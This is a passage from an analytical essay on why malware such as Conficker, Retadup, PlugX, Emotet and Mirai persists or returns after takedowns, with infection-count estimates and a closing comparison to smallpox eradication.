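Variant C could update machines that already had the worm but, unlike A and B, could not infect others. Comparing the variants therefore helps show whether new infections were occurring. In December 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer group that tracks botnets, published figures showing that the number of internet addresses with signs of A or B was rising, while the number with signs of C was falling (SecurityFocus, 2009).

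According to the Rendon Group's history, variant C was present at more than a million addresses in April 2009 and at 300,000 to 400,000 by early December, a drop of at least 60 per cent in eight months. If versions A and B were disappearing from machines at the same rate, a botnet of five million would have lost about 20,000 machines a day and needed as many new infections to keep its size. Symantec, an antivirus company, estimated in May 2009 that the worm was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. Both figures are rough, but together they suggest that versions A and B were replacing their losses in 2009.

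The comparison is imperfect because variant C's victims had seen advertisements for fake antivirus software, which may have alerted them to the infection and led them to clean their machines sooner than other people. Shadowserver's founder said that the total number of addresses peaked at just over 7 million in early October and fell to about 6.5 million by December, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in A and B unless the trends cover different periods. Asghari and colleagues, using corrected counts, found that infections in most countries peaked later, around the end of 2010.

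### Turning addresses into counts

The sinkhole logs, which ran from February 2009 to September 2014, record internet addresses rather than machines, and the two counts can differ greatly. In Germany an ISP typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. Over a week, an infected German laptop in daily use would look like seven machines, and a Dutch one like a single machine. During six weeks at the end of 2014 the sinkhole logged 12 million addresses, though probably only about a million machines were infected.

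Asghari and colleagues dealt with this overcounting by counting the different addresses in each hour and averaging the hourly counts. Few machines change address within an hour, so German machines were no longer counted several times. The method misses machines that are switched off or silent during the hour, so the count is too low, but this hardly affects the rate of decline as long as the missing proportion stays about the same.

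The researchers divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers. The sinkholes had sometimes stopped working, once for several weeks, which made infections seem to vanish and return. To correct for this, the researchers compared each weekly figure with the median for the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% that differed most.

The sample started with 64 countries: the members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the remaining members of the European Union, and 23 others with many infected machines. The final sample excludes Malaysia, where the gaps lasted for months, and India, where ISPs often put many customers behind one address. India's exclusion matters because the Rendon Group's history lists it among the places where infections were most concentrated.

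For each of the remaining 62 countries, they fitted a curve in two parts. Before the peak, the number of bots at time t is

**K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))**

This is logistic growth, which is fast while plenty of vulnerable machines remain and levels off as the number of bots approaches a ceiling, K. The growth rate is r, and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half of K. After the peak, the number is

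**H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))**

Here H is the height of the peak, t_P is its date, and γ is the rate at which the botnet shrinks. The curves fitted well, with R² values (the share of variation a curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1.

The researchers had also tried epidemic models. The basic SIR model fitted reasonably well, but for some countries quite different parameters fitted equally well, so nobody could have used them to compare national policies. The model also assumes that machines are never reinfected, though reinfection was a serious problem for some companies. The simpler curve has a drawback too, because its γ combines removals and new infections in a single net rate.

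### How fast the worm disappeared, and what made a difference

At the peak, the median country had one bot for every thousand broadband subscribers, but the figure ranged from one in ten thousand to more than one in a hundred. Countries where the worm spread faster mostly peaked earlier, which suggests that each country peaked when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. No outside event explains the timing, since Microsoft had released all its patches by early 2009 and the first arrests came in mid-2011, after the decline had started.

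The median decline of 37 per cent a year corresponds to a decay rate (γ) of 0.009 a week, or a half-life of about 18 months. The botnet shrank by about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest.

Asghari and colleagues then compared the curves with several national characteristics.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average broadband speed | Speed of growth | Weak negative correlation (−0.30) |
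| Share of computers with Windows XP or Vista | Peak infections per subscriber | Correlation of 0.55 |
| ICT development and software piracy | Peak infections per XP or Vista user | Together account for 78% of the variation |
| National anti-botnet centre | Rate of decline | No detectable difference (p = 0.54) |
| Speed at which XP and Vista lost market share | Rate of decline | Weak correlation (0.26) |

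The anti-botnet centres were the main reason for the study. Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had set up programmes in which ISPs warned customers with infected machines and helped them remove the malware. If such programmes made no difference, a gap between these countries and the others at least as large as the one in the data would still appear by chance more than half the time. The programmes may still have helped, since a comparison of so few countries with more than fifty others can only detect a large effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

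The study rules out some simple explanations for the lasting infections. Most infected machines were on the networks of ordinary ISPs, which the centres were meant to reach. The share was 89 per cent in Germany in 2010, for example, and 64 per cent in Japan. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed Conficker data to the ISPs. The ISPs may have ignored the data because the botnet no longer had an active operator. If so, cutting off the operators made cleanup less likely by removing the most obvious reason to pay for it.

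Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake on the ISPs' part. They compared Conficker's sinkhole logs with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15 per cent of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared and changing addresses may inflate this figure, but matching addresses day by day still showed a 6 per cent overlap. A computer that still had Conficker in 2014 had probably gone years without proper maintenance, and other malware could use the same weaknesses.

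Piracy had the strongest association with the size of the outbreak. Countries with high rates of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many bots per XP or Vista user at the peak as countries with low rates, for the same level of ICT (information and communications technology) development. Countries with low ICT development had 2.2 times as many as countries with high development, for the same level of piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that Microsoft would disable the copy, so they missed both the patch and the removal tool. These are correlations between countries, so poverty or weak institutions may account for part of them. The 78 per cent figure covers only how many machines caught the worm, and how quickly they lost it remained mostly unexplained.

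The decline may have come from people replacing their computers rather than cleaning them. Conficker could infect Windows 2000, XP, Vista and the server versions of that period, so replacing an infected machine with a Windows 7 one usually removed a host. Between January 2011 and June 2013, however, in many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of XP and Vista did. Market share is an imperfect measure, because it also falls when people buy an additional computer and keep the old one. Still, owners of infected machines were probably slower than average to replace them.

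Two North American ISPs that had warned their customers described problems with this approach. Some customers ignored repeated notices, and others cleaned their machines but were soon reinfected. For licensing reasons, the ISPs could not distribute a removal tool themselves and had to send people to various websites, which put some of them off. Both ISPs still had relatively low infection peaks, which Asghari and colleagues take as a sign that the warnings helped.

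Finland is their most hopeful example. Its national computer emergency team, telecoms regulator and main ISPs had been notifying customers with infected machines and cleaning up the infections since 2005, and its infection rates had been consistently low for years. A permanent system may well have advantages over a campaign that starts after an outbreak. But Finland is a single rich country, and its low rates may partly reflect the factors that kept infections down in other rich countries without such a system.

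### From a million machines to a few thousand

If nearly a million machines had the worm in late 2014 and infections kept declining at the median rate of 0.009 a week, about 3,600 machines would still have it in late 2026 (1,000,000 × e^(−5.6)). This estimate depends heavily on the rate.

| Annual decline | Left in late 2017 | Left in late 2020 | Left in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (slowest countries) | 458,000 | 210,000 | 44,000 |
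| 37% (median) | 246,000 | 60,000 | 3,600 |
| 50% (fast countries) | 125,000 | 16,000 | 240 |

The median rate of decline is probably too optimistic for the world as a whole, because infections last longer where cleanup is slow. If infections declined at the slowest rate among just a tenth of the million machines and at the median rate among the rest, about 4,400 machines in the slow group and 3,300 in the other would still be infected in late 2026. That total is more than twice the simple projection, which applies the median rate to every machine.

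There are other reasons to think that 3,600 is too low. India is missing from the data behind the median. The sinkhole also never recorded machines behind firewalls that block outgoing connections, and those machines belong largely to organisations, which may keep old equipment longer than households do. On the other hand, computers wear out, and one infected when new in 2008 would be 18 years old by 2026.

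Later reports contain much larger numbers. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017) gives a figure from the security company Trend Micro of 2,564,618 "successful infections" that year, more than ten times the number of machines that the median rate would leave. But a security company's total usually counts detections rather than machines. One infected computer can set off an alert each time it tries to copy the worm to its neighbours, and a machine that is repeatedly cleaned and reinfected could also be counted more than once. Such a total can also miss infected machines, because those with no security software produce no detections.

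The Trend Micro figure is therefore consistent with a few hundred thousand infected machines, and also with a decline that had slowed since 2014. It is good evidence that the worm was still active, but a poor guide to how many computers had it.

Some defenders also stopped monitoring for Conficker. In February 2014 the security team for Janet, the network that connects British universities and colleges, switched off its own monitoring because it produced only a handful of alerts a day and no longer justified the effort (Jisc, 2014). The team would still pass on reports from outside groups such as Shadowserver. This was sensible for one organisation, but if many do the same, everyone comes to depend on the same few sinkholes. Jisc, which runs Janet, also warned that its malware statistics often reflected its own team's activity more than outside events, so a fall in reported infections can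 mean that fewer people are counting them. Asghari and colleagues recommended that anti-botnet programmes help pay for sinkholes over the long term.

### Old worms in factories and hospitals

The clearest recent accounts of Conficker come from industry. In *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, Carhart and Hoff (2026) say it still spreads in industrial networks through the flaw it used in 2008. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Carhart and Hoff work for Dragos, which investigates break-ins at industrial sites and sells security products for them. Their evidence comes from organisations that asked for help, so it can't show how common the problem is.

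Conficker has persisted in industrial plants mostly because their equipment stays in use for so long. Offices replace computers every three to seven years, while a control system that a refinery installed in 2003 may still use Windows XP. Replacing it can cost millions and require a long shutdown, and sometimes the manufacturer no longer exists. Even a simple patch may need the manufacturer's approval and a halt in production, which some plants can arrange only once or twice a year. Turning off the file-sharing functions that the worm uses can break the connection between the machinery and its operators' screens.

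When a plant does clean its machines, the worm often comes back on an engineer's USB stick or a contractor's laptop that was infected at another site. Carhart and Hoff list these devices among the main reasons cleanups fail and have to start again, and some clients called Dragos only after two or three expensive attempts. Sality, an older virus that attaches itself to program files, is even harder to remove because a single infected file on a shared drive can reinfect every computer that opens it.

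Cutting a network off from the internet stops Conficker from receiving orders, but the worm can still spread inside the network because it needs no orders to do so. Isolation can even block a remedy. WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, checks for a particular domain name and stops if the name responds. A researcher slowed the outbreak by registering that name. Computers on an isolated network cannot reach it, so WannaCry may go on spreading there indefinitely.

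Carhart and Hoff write that finding between 10 and 70 distinct infections at older sites is not unusual. That range counts infections, not computers, so it cannot be compared with the projected 3,600 machines. The closest figure to a machine count in their paper comes from Trend Micro, which found Conficker on hundreds of industrial endpoints in 2020. This is far below the 60,000 machines projected for that year, but it covers only industrial computers, and presumably only those that Trend Micro could see.

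These infections can do harm even without an operator. A worm still uses memory and network capacity, and Carhart and Hoff say that old malware has crashed ageing computers and interrupted production. Robert M. Lee claims in the paper that Conficker has done more damage to industrial organisations than China, Russia and Iran combined, but he gives no figures. He is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells protection against Conficker and against attacks by those states.

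Removing the worm can do more harm than leaving it in place. In several cases that Carhart and Hoff describe, machines had run for years with a stable infection and failed only when somebody tried to clean them. Scans for infected computers have disrupted delicate network equipment, and unapproved antivirus software has invalidated safety certificates. Some plants therefore now leave the worm in place deliberately. Carhart and Hoff advise this as one of three options, if removal is riskier than the infection and the plant keeps watching for changes.

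Hospitals have similar difficulties. Health care accounted for 41 per cent of the infections in Trend Micro's 2017 figures, more than a million in all. A Trend Micro spokesman told CyberScoop that many medical systems cannot run security software or receive regular patches. Carhart's blog post *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) extends the paper's advice to hospitals and other places with computers that nobody can upgrade.

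### Equilibrium, remnant or both

Conficker infections on ordinary home and office computers have been declining since about 2011. During the plateau before the decline, the supply of susceptible hosts was already shrinking because most new computers came with a version of Windows that lacked the old flaw. The worm therefore passed its peak once it had reached most of the machines it could infect, even though the plateau had looked like an endemic equilibrium. Reinfections among the ISPs' customers show that it was still spreading, but its effective reproduction number must have been below 1, because infections fell steadily in country after country.

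Some industrial networks may be different. If a plant cleans its computers without closing the route the worm used to get in, the SIS model applies and the infection can settle at a lasting level. At plants where nobody removes the worm, it may already have reached every vulnerable machine. The number of infections is then constant because no machines are being infected or cleaned, and it will fall only when the plant replaces its equipment. USB sticks and contractors' laptops also act as reservoirs.

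The evidence for these local equilibria is much weaker than the evidence for the overall decline. It comes from incident responders' observations at sites that called them in, and nobody has published multi-year counts like those from the sinkhole. The best evidence for them is that cleanups repeatedly failed, since a remnant that had stopped spreading would not come back after removal.

The difference affects what defenders should do. For a forgotten home computer, removing the worm or scrapping the machine is usually enough. An industrial plant has to control USB sticks, visiting laptops and shared passwords first, or the cleanup is likely to fail. The difference also affects the projection, because as the home computers disappear, places where the worm can sustain itself will make up a growing share of the remaining infections, and the decline will slow or stop well before the number of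 infections reaches zero.

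## Other worms and botnets after takedown

Conficker is the best-measured worm that outlasted its takedown, but it was unusual in two ways. It accepted only files with its operators' digital signature, so defenders could not make it delete itself, and its operators seem to have abandoned it. In other cases, police deleted the malware remotely or someone revived it. The table compares what each takedown cut off, what remained, and what followed.

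| Malware | What defenders cut off or removed | What remained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retadup | The servers, and the worm on over 850,000 machines (2019) | USB sticks, offline computers, domain names free to register | Unknown people registered the names from 2024 and put the worm back to work |
| PlugX USB worm | One server address (2023), then the worm on several thousand machines (2024) | USB sticks and probably most infected machines | It can go on spreading without an operator |
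| Emotet | The servers, and the malware on about a million machines (2021) | Developers, their code, and another botnet that could spread it | New infections within ten months |
| Mirai | Its authors, who pleaded guilty in 2017 | Published source code and badly secured devices | Other people built new botnets from the code |
| Boot-sector viruses | Nothing, as there was no takedown | Copies on old floppy disks | They died out as people stopped using floppies |

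### How police made Retadup delete itself

Retadup is a Windows worm, discovered in 2017, that spreads on USB sticks and external drives. For each folder on a drive, it creates a shortcut with almost the same name, and anyone who opens the shortcut runs the worm. The disguise was good enough that the antivirus company Avast received hundreds of complaints from people who thought its software had flagged a harmless file. The operators mostly used infected machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, and sometimes installed ransomware or a password stealer.

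According to Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup*, the company began watching the worm closely in March 2019 and found a flaw in how it communicated with its server. Whoever controlled the server could send a reply that made the worm delete itself, without running any new program on the victim's computer. Most of the servers were in France, so Avast took the idea to the French Gendarmerie, which needed a prosecutor's approval. The preparations had to stay secret because, if the operators had noticed them, they could have sent ransomware to hundreds of thousands of machines to make a final profit from the botnet.

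The approval came in July 2019, and the Gendarmerie replaced the operators' server with its own. Several thousand infected machines contacted it in the first second. By the time Avast published its account, the operation had removed more than 850,000 infections, a far faster decline than Conficker's.

The Retadup figure is also unusually reliable because the investigators could count machines instead of internet addresses. Each infected machine sent an identifier that combined its hard disk's serial number with its Windows version.

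### Old sticks and lapsed domain names

The replacement server could clean only the machines that contacted it. CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026) points out that the worm could survive on USB sticks and on computers without internet access. It could spread from there without a server, because Retadup automatically copies itself to any connected drive.

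In 2024, unknown people began registering the domain names that Retadup's operators had once used. The names are written into each copy of the worm, so surviving copies started receiving commands again. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* made the revival public in November 2026. The new operators first used the worm to install SmokeLoader, then switched to CoffeeLoader in early 2025. Both are loaders, programs that install other malware.

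Antipov (2026), in *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили*, reports that the worm needed no major updates. Kaspersky's researchers found that a 2017 copy could still exchange commands with the server in August 2026. The original developers may be behind the revival, but other criminals could have registered the old names just as easily.

Keeping those domain names registered might have prevented this, because each copy of Retadup has a fixed set, whereas Conficker generated new ones every day. But someone would have had to keep renewing them for as long as infected USB sticks existed, and in 2019 the botnet appeared to be gone.

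Reports of the revival's size disagree about what was counted. CNews writes that Kaspersky's products blocked about 15,000 attempted attacks between January and September 2026, while Antipov writes that they blocked attempts on about 15,000 computers. These are not equivalent, because one computer can account for many attempts. Neither figure is comparable with the 850,000 of 2019, which counted infected machines, whereas Kaspersky counted infections that its software prevented.

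Kaspersky's figures also cover only its own customers. Over 85 per cent of Retadup's victims in 2019 had no third-party antivirus software, so the people most likely to catch the worm are largely missing from the new count. The list of worst-affected countries (Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia) partly reflects where people use Kaspersky's products.

The 2019 operation was still worthwhile, because it achieved its main aims for about five years. According to Avast, these were to stop the operators from running destructive malware on a large scale and from further abusing the infected machines. The police could presumably use the same flaw again if they gained control of the new servers, but this would not remove CoffeeLoader, a separate program that checks the digital signature on the code it receives.

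USB sticks are also still a practical way to spread malware. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a cryptocurrency-stealing worm that spread through malicious shortcuts on USB devices, much as Retadup does.

### A botnet for seven dollars

Chinese espionage groups have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, since at least 2008. In 2020 a group that researchers call Mustang Panda added the ability to spread on USB sticks, to reach computers with no internet connection. The worm also copies certain files to a hidden folder on the stick, so that the stick can carry them off such a computer. It soon spread far beyond any single espionage target. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos describes outbreaks of one variant in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

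One version of the PlugX worm contacts a single fixed internet address. By September 2023 no server was answering there, and the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX*, by Aimé and Meslay, reports that the company's researchers expected a few thousand victims, as in their usual sinkholes, but received about a thousand requests a second. Between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted the sinkhole each day, and more than 2.5 million, in more than 170 countries, did so over six months.

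TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* reports that PlugX sends no unique identifier, so the sinkhole could count only addresses, as with Conficker. That count doesn't support the headline's claim of millions of devices. At 95,000 addresses a day, six months would produce about 17 million daily sightings, or roughly seven days for each of the 2.5 million addresses counted. The infected computers' addresses probably kept changing, which inflated the total, since it is hard to believe that most of the computers went quiet after a week when the daily total stayed so high.

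The number of infected machines was therefore probably much closer to 100,000 than to 2.5 million. It could still have been well above 100,000, because many offices put all their computers behind one address and some computers are not online every day. The sinkhole also covered only one of the four server addresses that researchers had linked to the worm, and it could not detect infections on isolated networks.

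A botnet without an operator can still be dangerous, as the $7 purchase shows. PlugX encrypts its messages with a key that is partly built into the worm and partly supplied by the server, and it has no other way to check who is sending commands. This weak encryption made it easy for anyone who obtained the address to remove the worm or take control of the infected machines. Conficker's signature check had at least protected its victims from this kind of takeover.

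### Cleaning a computer and missing the stick

Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to remove PlugX remotely. The simpler one uses a self-delete command that PlugX's developers had included. The server can clean each infected computer with a single reply, which is the same for all of them. But the command doesn't clean infected USB sticks, even those plugged in at the time, and a stick can reinfect the computer when the owner next opens the stick.

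The other method takes six replies to send a small removal program. The program cleans the computer and any infected stick plugged into it, then moves the owner's files out of the hidden folder where the worm had put them. This is more thorough but much more intrusive, because it rearranges folders and deletes data on somebody else's stick. It still misses every stick that isn't plugged in when the program runs. The two researchers concluded that the way the worm spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

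The removal program could stay on the computer and clean USB sticks as they were plugged in, but then it would be a permanent program that nobody had asked for, installed through a security hole. Aimé and Meslay's version does not stay on the computer.

### Permission to clean other people's computers

Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every machine that contacted its server, but it worried about the legal consequences and left the decision to each country's police, cybersecurity authorities and computer emergency teams. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* explains that it was not always clear which country a computer was in, because some computers reach the internet through another country by satellite or virtual private network. Each government therefore had to list the networks it agreed to have cleaned. Sekoia would then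 give that government access to the disinfection system for three months.

French authorities began their operation on 18 July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records, 22 showed interest in disinfection, and 10 went ahead with it. In total, the campaign sent 59,475 removal commands or programs to 5,539 addresses.

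The Hacker News (2024) quotes Sekoia as saying that the number of addresses was small because the countries that asked for disinfection were not the most infected ones, and some listed only particular networks or addresses. Legal permission therefore largely determined which machines were cleaned, and few of the most infected countries gave it. In a one-day snapshot, about 15 countries accounted for more than 80 per cent of infections, led by Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia.

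The United States used Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country if they are in five or more judicial districts. The FBI had already relied on the rule in 2021, when it asked to remove web shells (small programs that let an intruder back in) from Microsoft Exchange email servers (US Department of Justice, 2021, affidavit). For PlugX, the FBI obtained nine 14-day warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The operation deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

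The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which the FBI wrote for the ninth warrant, addresses the obvious objections. The FBI had tested the self-delete command and found that it affected no legitimate files. It would collect no content from the computers, and it would tell owners about the deletion afterwards, through their internet service providers, because early publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware. This argument for delay is rather weak, since Sekoia had published its findings in April 2024 and the French authorities had announced their own operation in July.

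There is a good case for deleting malware without asking owners first. The affidavit states that they are typically unaware of the infection, and an infected computer can pass the worm to other people. The alternative is to notify them, and Senki's *PlugX Infections* describes how the Shadowserver Foundation gives network operators details of infected computers. However, experience with Conficker suggests that many warnings have no effect. But a government that deletes malware remotely is running commands on the computers of people it does not suspect of anything, and a mistake could damage thousands of machines at once. The self-delete command was easy to justify because it does so little, but a more intrusive program would be harder to justify.

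### A steady rate of removal

The campaign's numbers also suggest that PlugX was harder to clear than Retadup. Each address received almost 11 removal commands or programs on average. Some addresses must have had many computers behind them, but the same computer could also have requested commands again after a USB stick reinfected it.

The affidavit mentions "a consistent rate of disinfection" from August to December 2024. If this means a steady number of machines each day, it is surprising, because most infected computers in regular use would have contacted the server within the first two weeks, and far fewer should have turned up under later warrants. The total of 4,258 averages about 33 a day over the 128 days. A steady rate could mean that many infected computers seldom go online, or that USB sticks kept infecting new computers and reinfecting cleaned ones. The FBI concluded that numerous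 American computers still had the worm and that it needed another warrant.

At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The 4,258 equal less than a tenth of that number but are probably a larger share of the machines, because many of the addresses would have belonged to machines already counted under another address.

### Emotet came back from its developers

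Emotet appeared in 2014 and spread through attachments to spam emails. Its operators could use an infected computer to send more spam, or install other malware on it, including programs that let in ransomware gangs. Unlike Retadup or PlugX, Emotet was a business that depended on people to run it.

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure (Eurojust, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). It included several hundred servers (OCCRP, *Europol*, 2021), and Ukrainian police identified two of the people involved. On 25 April, police used the captured servers to uninstall Emotet from infected machines, roughly one million of them according to SecurityWeek (2021). SecurityWeek credits the Dutch police with the removal, while HKCERT (2021), Hong Kong's computer emergency team, credits the German police.

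This cleanup was about as complete as any on record. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes the entire botnet as effectively wiped out. Leftover parts of the old system sent a few Emotet emails in the weeks after the January seizure, then stopped. Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, reports that new emails appeared on 15 November 2021 with infected Excel and Word files attached.

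HKCERT reports that the new Emotet botnet grew when another botnet, Trickbot, installed Emotet on machines it already controlled. Emotet had once done the same for Trickbot. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 Trickbot victims after a takedown had targeted that botnet too. The two botnets resemble the linked towns in the measles models, except that criminals presumably arranged for Trickbot to spread Emotet, whereas travellers carry measles by accident.

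Emotet would have returned even if the April operation had removed every copy from every victim's machine, because the developers would still have had the program and just as many people would have opened a convincing attachment. The developers and their code were the reservoir, so keeping Emotet away would have required arresting enough of the developers or shutting down Trickbot at the same time. HKCERT reports that two people were arrested, which was evidently not enough.

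Emotet also returned sooner than Retadup, after ten months rather than about five years. An active criminal business has more reason to rebuild its botnet than strangers do to look for an abandoned worm, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Mirai's code is available to anyone

Arresting every developer would not have stopped Mirai either. Mirai infects internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders, originally by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. In September 2016 one of its developers posted the source code on a hacking forum. In 2017 three Americans pleaded guilty to creating it, but by then other people were running their own versions.

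Antonakakis and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed the outbreak for seven months and estimated that it peaked at about 600,000 infected devices. Mirai originally stayed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. This rarely helped for long, because if the owner hadn't changed the password, another infected device would soon find it and log in again. The SIS model describes this cycle of recovery and reinfection well.

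Taking down one Mirai botnet may help another. Mirai removes some competing malware from the devices it infects and blocks the routes rivals use to get in. When defenders cut off one botnet's operator and owners restart their devices, whoever scans for those devices next can infect them.

Mirai's descendants are now larger than the original. The journalist Brian Krebs traced Aisuru, a botnet behind record-breaking attacks in 2025, to the Mirai code published in 2016. The Chinese research group XLab estimated in September 2025 that Aisuru had about 300,000 devices. Cloudflare, which protects websites against such attacks, estimated one to four million in its report on the third quarter of that year. The gap is probably due more to different estimation methods than to growth, but the higher estimate is well above Mirai's peak.

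Whether this counts as Mirai persisting depends on whether the original botnet or its program has to survive. The 2016 botnet is gone, and its descendants infect devices through flaws the original did not use. But defenders still face the same basic program on the same kinds of badly secured devices, so the distinction makes little practical difference to them.

### Viruses that disappeared with the floppy disk

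Some malware does disappear, such as the boot-sector viruses that were among the most common computer viruses of the early 1990s. They were stored in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. If somebody restarted a computer with an infected floppy in the drive, the virus copied itself to the hard disk, and from there to other floppies. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's data showed that antivirus software alone did not eliminate these viruses quickly.

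Floppy-disk viruses died out without a police operation, as people began to exchange files by email and on CDs and computers without a floppy drive became normal. Sony, one of the last large manufacturers of floppy disks, stopped selling them in Japan in 2011.

Floppy-disk viruses could decline while millions of disks were still in use. Suppose each infected computer infected three others on average before somebody cleaned it. Once people shared floppies only a quarter as often, each infected computer would infect 0.75 others, so the number of infections would fall. Cleaning all the disks would have been hopeless, but the change in habits made it unnecessary. Infected floppies must still exist in cupboards, but this reservoir has hardly any computers left to infect.

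Such a reservoir can do little if the virus no longer has a good way to spread. In 2007, the German company Medion mistakenly sold laptops infected with Stoned.Angelina, a boot-sector virus from 1994 that had somehow got into the production process. The virus could spread only through floppy disks, which few people still used, so the laptops did not start a new epidemic.

By the definitions used for diseases, these viruses may be eradicated but are not extinct, since antivirus companies and collectors keep copies. Their eradication is itself assumed, because nobody certifies that a computer virus has stopped spreading.

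Waiting for platforms to disappear is a slow and unreliable way to eliminate other malware. Conficker still runs on old factory computers, and Retadup has not lost its platform. Most of Retadup's victims in 2019 used Windows 7, but the worm carries the program it needs to run its script, and people still open shortcuts on USB sticks. Emotet spreads through email attachments, which will not go out of use for a very long time.

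### Why the record favours malware that returns

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often malware returns after a takedown, since they are well known partly because the malware returned. Suppose police shut down a hundred botnets and ten return. Security companies will write about the ten, since their customers need protection from them, but few people will publish a report on a botnet that did not return. A reader of those reports could easily conclude that takedowns usually fail.

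The older studies by Kephart and White and by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani started from lists of known viruses, including the many that failed. A similar list of botnet takedowns, with regular checks on each botnet for several years afterwards, would give a much better estimate of how many botnets return.

Reports can also miss worms and botnets that survive. Nobody knew how many machines still had the PlugX worm until Sekoia bought the server address that it contacts, and Sekoia's researchers had guessed far too low. People considered Retadup dead for years while copies remained on USB sticks. So while some of the botnets that nobody writes about have died out, others are still contacting a server address that no one is watching.

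## Smallpox and rinderpest: how two viruses were eradicated

In many countries, health workers kept looking for smallpox for at least two years after the last known case, a kind of search that nobody has made for computer worms. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, which decides WHO's policies, accepted the evidence that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide.

*Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988) is WHO's own history of the campaign. It is an insiders' account, since Henderson led WHO's smallpox unit until 1977 and Fenner chaired the commission that certified eradication, but it describes the programme's mistakes and shortages at length.

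### From vaccinating everyone to finding every case

Industrialised countries had got rid of endemic smallpox by the 1950s, mainly through vaccination. In 1959 the Assembly adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate the disease worldwide, but gave the plan almost no money. According to the history's closing chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on smallpox until 1966. That year the Assembly approved $2.4 million a year by a very narrow margin, and the Intensified Programme began on 1 January 1967. Smallpox was then endemic in 31 countries and territories. It infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them.

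The plan combined mass vaccination with a reporting system that would find outbreaks so that teams could contain them. Vaccinators were to reach at least 80 per cent of people everywhere. The planners chose this figure because they thought a well-run campaign could achieve it. It had no epidemiological basis, as *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* explains. Smallpox was still spreading in India, Indonesia and Pakistan even though more than three quarters of people there already had full or partial immunity.

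William Foege, who headed the work in eastern Nigeria, tried another approach in December 1966 because his team was waiting for vehicles and supplies. When a missionary told them of smallpox in a small village, they borrowed transport and vaccinated people there and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with a radio network helped them find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, which they stopped within three weeks. By the end of June 1967 the virus seemed to have stopped spreading in the region. The programme had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, about 6 per cent.

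Eastern Nigeria was a favourable place to try this. Smallpox usually arrived from the north and did not persist in most of the region, so the team was mostly stopping imported outbreaks. Civil war then interrupted the work, and the team could not keep checking for new cases. But the approach also worked well across West and Central Africa, where 20 countries combined it with mass vaccination. *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998) reports that the last cases there occurred in May 1970, much sooner than expected.

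Finding smallpox cases was practical because there were few chains of infection to break. Each person with smallpox had caught it from someone else about two weeks earlier, so an unbroken chain produces at least 25 to 50 cases a year. A country with 500 cases a year therefore has no more than 10 to 20 chains. Breaking 20 chains is much easier than vaccinating millions of people, and easier still in the season when the virus spreads least. Isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts lowers the effective reproduction number around each case, even if immunity across the country hardly changes.

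Many officials were slow to accept this. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* describes how A. R. Rao interrupted transmission in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but failed to persuade other states to copy him. Programme directors often called cases "sporadic", as though smallpox could appear from nowhere, when they had not found the person who passed it on.

### India, 1973 to 1975

India adopted the new strategy nationally in 1973. That autumn Lawrence Brilliant and WHO's Isao Arita went to West Bengal to start the first statewide search for hidden cases, in a population of 60 million, according to Brilliant's *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India*. Reported cases rose at first, and in 1974 the country had an epidemic of 188,000 cases and 31,000 deaths, concentrated in a few states. Some of the increase probably came from better counting. Fenner and colleagues use an estimate that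 officials in India heard of only about 2 per cent of cases in 1967.

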